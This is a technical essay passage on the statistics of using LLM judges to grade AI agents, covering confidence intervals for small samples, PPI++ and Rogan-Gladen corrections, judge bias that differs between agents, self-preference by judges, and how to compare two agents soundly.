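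Miller computed clustered standard errors for three question-answering benchmarks whose questions come in related groups. The clustered errors were 1.1, 1.9 and 3.1 times the ordinary standard errors.

The labelled runs used to correct a success rate can be clustered too. Resampling whole tasks, as for kappa, accounts for this. Each new sample keeps a task's labelled and unlabelled runs together, and you use it to recompute the pass rates, the weight or error rates, and the corrected success rate.

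Fiedler resamples the labelled and unlabelled items separately, which is right when the two groups have no tasks in common. If they share tasks, separate resampling would break the link between runs of the same task.

You need the wider interval that clustering gives if you want to estimate the agent's success rate on similar tasks that nobody has tried yet. If you only want its success rate on these 100 tasks, the variation between tasks is irrelevant, and many attempts at each will give a precise answer.

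### Noise from the judge

Sun and colleagues report that roughly 8% of verdicts change on a re-run. If that rate applied to the running example, judging the same 1,000 runs again would typically move the corrected rate by about a percentage point.

The intervals above already include this noise if the judge gives one fresh verdict per run. The judge's sensitivity and specificity then reflect both its random and its consistent errors, as does the variance of the pass rate, so adding a separate term would count the noise twice.

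Treating repeated verdicts as extra data causes problems, since three verdicts on each of 1,000 runs still cover only 1,000 runs. You can combine the verdicts by majority vote, but then the labelled runs need to be judged by majority vote too, because the vote has different error rates from a single verdict.

Storing each verdict and reusing it can also hide the noise, because the stored verdicts always give the same success rate, even if a new set would give a different one. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), which uses judges to rank items, queries each pair once in its main experiments and keeps the answer. For 43% of the pairs, the judge's own probability of choosing the first item was between 0.2 and 0.8, so many stored answers could easily have been different.

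### Fewer than 100 runs

Most of the formulas in this section rely on the normal approximation, which can fail in small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using this approximation for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. One of its examples is a 20-question benchmark of tool-using agents.

If an agent succeeds on all 20 of its tasks, the textbook interval runs from 100% to 100%. Bootstrapping gives the same result, because every resample contains only successes. The Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

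In September 2026, Arawjo released evalstats, a free Python package for analysing small evaluations, along with the simulations behind its default methods. For pass/fail data, the simulations covered true success rates from 2% to 98%. They also included small samples from large benchmarks, with the full results serving as the true answer. The Wilson interval did best for a single success rate with 15 to 100 runs.

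Bootstrap intervals were too narrow in almost all cases, and Arawjo strongly advises against using them with fewer than 100 items. The exception was the smooth bootstrap, which adds a little random noise to each resample. It worked only for ratings and continuous scores, and its intervals tended to be too wide.

This warning applies to the task resampling described above. The sample size there is the number of tasks, so 1,000 runs on 30 tasks probably count as a small sample. Without a judge, one cautious option is again to keep a single random attempt per task and use the Wilson interval.

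With few runs, it may also be simpler to leave the judge out. Suppose you have 100 runs, label 30 of them at random and use a judge as good as the one in the running example. Arawjo gives a formula for the number of human labels this is worth:

30 / (1 − 0.54 × (1 − 30/100)) = 48.

The judge adds the equivalent of 18 labels. Labelling the other 70 runs by hand would take about 55 hours at Sun and colleagues' pace, but many tasks are much quicker to check than theirs.

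Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each agent, and evalstats does not compute a PPI correction with fewer than 15. To keep the estimate stable with so few labels, evalstats also adjusts the PPI++ weight for the uncertainty in estimating that weight.

If the judge agrees with the human label on every run in a small sample, the PPI++ interval can be too narrow. After 30 matches out of 30, PPI++ calculates the interval as if the judge made no errors, which gives about ±3 points with 1,000 unlabelled runs and a success rate near 50%. But a judge that is wrong 5% of the time could easily match all 30 labels, and an error rate of nearly 10% is still plausible. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary labelled runs, one that the judge wrongly passes and one that it wrongly fails, and disclosing this with the result.

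## Comparing two agents graded by the same judge

When the same judge grades two agents, the measured gap between them is about right only if the judge makes each kind of error equally often on both agents' runs. A judge that passes too many runs inflates both agents' scores, but this bias doesn't cancel out if it inflates one score more than the other.

Suppose agents A and B both succeed 40% of the time, and the judge passes 95% of each agent's successes. The judge's specificity is 0.80 on A's runs but 0.70 on B's, because B's closing reports are more persuasive.

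| | Agent A | Agent B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Judge's pass rate | 50% | 56% | 6 points |
| Both corrected with A's error rates | 40% | 48% | 8 points |
| Each corrected with its own error rates | 40% | 40% | 0 |

With 1,000 independent runs per agent, the 95% interval for the gap in pass rates is 1.6 to 10.4 points. This excludes zero, so B looks clearly better. Correcting both pass rates with the judge's error rates on A widens the false gap.

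### Why a shared correction widens the gap

If the error rates really are the same for both agents, the gap in pass rates equals J times the true gap. With J = 0.75, a true gap of 10 points shows up as 7.5. The Rogan-Gladen correction undoes this shrinkage. When both agents share one set of error rates, the specificity cancels and the corrected gap is simply

(pass rate of B − pass rate of A) / J.

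The division enlarges any false gap along with the true one. If θ is B's true success rate and J comes from A's runs, the error in B's corrected rate is

[θ × (sensitivity on B − sensitivity on A) + (1 − θ) × (specificity on A − specificity on B)] / J.

In the example this is 0.60 × 0.10 / 0.75 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points. With a J of 0.30 and the same difference in specificity, it would be 20 percentage points.

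Dividing by a positive J can't change which agent scores higher, so a shared correction doesn't help decide which of two agents is better. Fiedler shows that switching to PPI++ doesn't avoid this problem when it has to use labels from a different model. The only weight that then removes the judge's bias is 1/J, which makes PPI++ the same as Rogan-Gladen.

### Fiedler's simulations and case study

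In May 2026, Fiedler simulated comparisons between two models with a true gap of 5 points. In one set of simulations, J differed by 0.05 between the models while its overall level varied. The intervals from the shared correction missed the true gap too often even at moderate J, and more often as J fell. In the other set, J was 0.3 for one model and up to 0.3 higher for the other. At the largest difference, the shared correction had more bias and worse coverage than the raw verdicts. PPI++ with labels for each model performed well in both sets.

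The case study used multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, answered by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The judges graded exam answers rather than agents' runs, but the statistical problem is the same.

The labels came from a random third of the questions. The shared correction used only Qwen's labels, as if Qwen were the current model and Gemma 3 a new model with no labels. The table shows Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals. The methods in the last two rows use twice as many labels as the shared correction.

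| | Biology, Mistral Large | Biology, Gemma 4 | Maths, Mistral Large | Maths, Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J on Gemma 3's answers | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| J on Qwen's answers | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −3.8 (−7.0 to −0.7) |
| Shared Rogan-Gladen | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) |
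| Separate Rogan-Gladen | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.8 (−8.6 to +7.2) |
| Separate PPI++ | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) | −0.4 (−4.4 to +3.7) |

Gemma 3 was better than Qwen in biology, but the raw verdicts from both judges put it well behind. Mistral Large passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. The shared correction then divided the raw difference of −12.7 by 0.38, giving −33.0.

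PPI++ got the sign of the difference right but overshot by about 9 points. The overshoot was nearly the same with both judges, and PPI++ depends mostly on the labels when J is low. The study used only one random split, so the labelled third may by chance have contained questions that suited Gemma 3.

The maths results are more worrying because the warning signs were weak. For both judges, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the raw verdicts and the shared correction showed a clear win for Qwen when the two agents were nearly tied.

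Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, with intervals. This is useful, but J can be the same for both models even when the judge is more lenient towards one, which distorts the comparison. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 on agent A's runs, and 0.95 and 0.75 on agent B's. J is 0.70 for both, but if both agents succeed 40% of the time, the judge passes 48% of A's runs and 53% of B's.

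Engineering questions gave a similar result. The interval for the difference in Mistral Large's J between Gemma 3 and Qwen included zero, but the interval for the difference in its specificity (0.64 for Gemma 3 and 0.80 for Qwen) did not. The true gap between the two agents was 1.2 points, but the raw verdicts gave 9.3 and the shared correction gave 20.8. Sensitivity and specificity should therefore be compared separately, in addition to J.

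### How much error rates differ between real agents

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) measured this on agents' work. The main test used 35 versions of a coding agent, each built on a different model or configuration, and 250 real software issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The judges read each issue and the agent's code change, and the project's tests supplied the true labels.

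The share of failed changes that the judges passed varied widely between agents, from 2% to 69% for GPT-6 Sol and from 8% to 95% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The judges were more lenient towards stronger agents. Even on the same issues, they passed failures by the better half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than failures by the other half. A follow-up with eight configurations of another coding agent, OpenHands, showed the same pattern.

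Some of those failures may have been good work that the tests wrongly rejected. GPT-5.5, given the reference solution, reviewed changes that were labeled as failed but that most judges had passed. It disputed 23% of those labels, about equally often for strong and weak agents, so wrong labels probably don't explain the pattern.

Li then compared 20 pairs of versions, such as an agent before and after a model upgrade, using three judges for each pair. In 8 of the 60 comparisons, an improvement was significant by the judge's raw verdicts but not by the tests, and in 3 it was significant only by the tests. For one pair, the newer version scored 0.4 points lower on the tests, a difference well within chance, but two judges rated it significantly higher, by 8.0 and 9.6 points. When the tests showed a significant difference, no judge showed a significant one in the opposite direction. Simulated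 judges with the same error rates for every agent disagreed with the tests even more often, because their verdicts make real differences look smaller.

Reusing the old version's error rates was much worse than making no correction. The average error in the gap rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points, and the correction made the estimate worse in 59 of 60 comparisons. The judges' median J on these pairs was only 0.19 to 0.38, so small differences in error rates became large errors in the gap.

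A judge did reverse an established difference in a smaller test, on customer-service conversations from the benchmark τ-bench. On retail tasks, GPT-4o's true success rate was 9 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but GPT-6 Sol's verdicts put it 17.8 points higher, with an interval of 11.8 to 24.1. The written policy prohibited agents from calling a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and GPT-4o broke it much less often. The true labels did not take the rule into account, but GPT-6 Sol cited it in about a third of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations. The judge was partly applying a stricter definition of success, which penalized Claude more than GPT-4o.

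A judge's sensitivity can also vary with the length of the run. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three judges of web agents, in which the judges' sensitivity was 0.84 to 0.88 on the shortest third of runs and 0.18 to 0.48 on the longest. An agent that succeeds through longer runs would look worse with such a judge, although length alone may not have caused the drop.

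Persuasive closing reports, the cause given in the example, could plausibly sway a judge, but Li found no sign of this in a randomised test. Showing judges the agent's final message along with the code change altered their pass rate on about 820 failures by between −1.5 and +0.6 percentage points, well within chance. The result may not carry over to judges of computer use, which depend more on the agent's text than judges of code, who can inspect the work itself.

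Many studies are too small to show whether a judge's error rate differs between two agents. *MobileGym* (2026), a paper on a platform for training phone agents, reports that a judge got 11.9% of a trained agent's runs wrong (seven runs) and 8.5% of the untrained version's (five runs).

### Do judges favour their own model family?

A judge may prefer answers from its own model family because it is biased or because they are better, and a fair test has to separate the two. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) held the answers fixed and changed the judge, testing, for example, whether Qwen's answers got more support from a Qwen judge than from other judges. Across 9,312 judgements of paired answers, judges from all four families tested favoured their own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other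 families mostly measured answer quality. That comparison made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi, a weaker family, almost unbiased, although the fixed-answer method gave 7.6 points for both.

Most other evidence on written answers also suggests that judges favour their own outputs. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a test on medical answers, each of eight judges ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found the bias even with objective criteria. In the worst case, GPT-5 was 20 times more likely to overrate its own outputs than those of unrelated models. But *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no favouritism between one OpenAI and one Anthropic model.

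The evidence is less clear for agents. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) had four judges score simulated complaint conversations, and each judge gave its largest advantage to agents from its own family, though the advantage GPT-5 gave was small. But these were quality scores, not verdicts checked against true labels.

Where true labels exist, the results conflict. On web runs, Li found that a Claude judge passed Claude's failures 5.7 points more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, while a Llama judge passed Llama's failures 7.9 points less often. Only 3 of 14 such comparisons were distinguishable from chance.

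I would therefore avoid using a judge from one agent's family to decide a close comparison, but I wouldn't assume that a judge from a third family treats both agents alike. The differences Li found between coding agents are much larger than most of these family effects.

### Why high agreement doesn't make a significance test safe

Researchers often compare a judge with a sample of human labels, report a high kappa, and then run a significance test on the raw verdicts. In the running example, this produces too many false positives. The judge's kappa with the true labels, pooled over A and B, is 0.66, which counts as "substantial agreement" on a widely used scale. The agents are equally good, so a test at the 5% level should find a difference 5% of the time. On the raw verdicts, it finds one 14% of the time with 100 runs per agent, 77% with 1,000, and almost always with 10,000.

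Kappa is the same in all three cases because it pools the errors on both agents' runs. The false gap comes from how unevenly those errors are split between the agents, and it is easier to detect with more runs because there is less noise.

Arawjo simulated many kinds of biased judge and found that false positives can be most common when agreement is high. For ratings, false positives peaked when agreement was 0.80 to 0.90 on most measures, a range labelled "almost perfect" on the same scale, and returned to 5% only above 0.99. This is probably because a judge with little random noise scores well on agreement, but low noise also makes it easier for the test to detect a small consistent bias. For pass/fail verdicts, a higher kappa reduced the risk, but the false-positive rate could still be about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

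Arawjo showed with real essays how this could mislead a careful researcher. Six models scored 860 essays on four topics, and Arawjo averaged their scores. The averages had a weighted kappa of 0.66 against two trained raters on 30 essays per topic. A test on the uncorrected averages found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), and three of the six pairs of topics differed significantly. The human scores for all 860 essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47), and neither did the models' scores after a PPI correction (p = 0.31). When Arawjo redrew the labelled sample 300 times, the corrected analysis falsely found a difference in 3.7% of draws.

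Bias can also hide a real improvement. In another demonstration, with synthetic data, a judge that preferred long answers found no difference between two versions of a writing assistant. The correction recovered a gain of 1.4 points out of 25 for the more concise version, close to the 1.5 points built into the data.

Arawjo's thresholds for a useful judge, a ρ² of at least 0.4 and never below 0.2, indicate whether the judge will save enough labels to be worth using after the correction. The correction is necessary at any level of agreement, so meeting these thresholds doesn't justify running tests on raw verdicts either.

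### Running the comparison

A sound comparison of two agents goes like this:

1. Run both agents on the same tasks, and give the judge the same prompt and the same kind of record for each.
2. Choose some of those tasks at random, and have people label both agents' runs on each one without seeing the verdicts. Don't use these runs to tune the judge's prompt.
3. Report the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each agent, and the differences between agents, all with intervals.
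4. For each task, subtract A's result from B's. Do this for the true labels and for the verdicts, and apply PPI++ to these differences.
5. If you compare more than two agents, adjust for the number of comparisons.

Using the same tasks removes much of the luck in which tasks each agent got. Suppose people label both agents' runs on 200 tasks. B succeeds where A fails on 38 of them, and A succeeds where B fails on 22, so B is 8 points ahead. The standard error of a paired difference is

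√[(share of tasks where the outcomes differ − difference²) / number of tasks],

or √[(0.30 − 0.0064) / 200] = 0.038. The interval is 8 ± 7.5 points. If A succeeds on 40% of tasks and B on 48%, treating the two sets of runs as unrelated would give ±9.7, and the interval would include zero.

With PPI++, the estimate becomes

labelled difference + λ × (judged difference on unlabelled tasks − judged difference on labelled tasks).

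In the example with two equally good agents, both judged differences include the false gap of 6 points, so it cancels, apart from sampling error. This holds however biased the judge is against one agent, provided the labelled tasks are a random sample.

A judge saves fewer labels when comparing two agents than when estimating one agent's success rate. Two agents mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the gap between them depends on the few tasks where they differ, and the judge's errors on either agent's runs can obscure it. In Li's data, the median correlation between judged and true differences was 0.46 for web agents and 0.21 for coding agents (ρ² of about 0.21 and 0.05). By Arawjo's thresholds, the typical coding judge wasn't worth using. With 80 labelled tasks, PPI++ intervals for coding agents were only 5% narrower than intervals from the labels alone, and ordinary PPI intervals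 were a third wider.

Li's 95% PPI++ intervals for coding agents contained the true difference 89.5% of the time with 20 labelled tasks and about 94% of the time with 80.

Eight agents make 28 pairs, and testing each pair at the 5% level makes at least one false finding likely even with perfect labels. To correct for this, Holm's method sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/28, the next with 0.05/27 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. For intervals, the Šidák correction raises each confidence level, here to 99.8%, so that all 28 intervals contain their true values about 95% of the time. Arawjo's package evalstats uses the Šidák correction for intervals and less conservative relatives of Holm's method for p-values.

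Comparisons between agents must also account for related tasks, such as those from the same software project. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good agents on 400 tasks from 40 projects. Treating the tasks as independent produced at least one false difference in 19% of simulations, even with Holm's correction for multiple comparisons. Treating each project as a unit reduced this to 3.5%. They also suggest publishing a range of ranks for each agent. If one of the eight is significantly worse than two others and significantly better than three, its range is 3 to 5.

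The number of labels should be fixed in advance. If you check an ordinary 95% interval after every new label and stop when it looks decisive, the interval will miss the true value far more than 5% of the time. Ameur and colleagues describe intervals that remain valid under repeated checking, but they are wider.

### Which labels you can reuse

If you change the judge, you can keep all the human labels because they describe the runs. You only need to run the new judge on the same labelled runs and count its errors. This requires the full records of those runs and an unchanged definition of success.

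For a new agent, PPI++ needs labels from that agent's own runs. Rogan-Gladen can reuse the old error rates only if they still hold, as Lee and colleagues assume. Re-running the judge on old labelled runs shows whether the judge has changed, but not how it grades the new agent's failures.

Checking the assumption requires new labels, often many. In the example, the judge's specificity is 0.80 for A and 0.70 for B. With 120 labelled failures per agent, the interval for that difference would typically run from about −1 to 21 points, so you could easily and wrongly conclude that the old error rates still hold. You would need about 290 labelled failures per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

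Reweighting old error rates for the new agent can reduce the need for new labels, but the estimates can be inaccurate even when the error rates are measured separately for short and long runs or for different kinds of task. Ameur and colleagues simulated this with 48 combinations of run length, task type and tool use. Even with 4,800 old labels, some combinations had too few examples, and the estimated success rates were off by 7.7 points on average. Labelling a random 12% of the new agent's runs reduced the average error to about 2 points.
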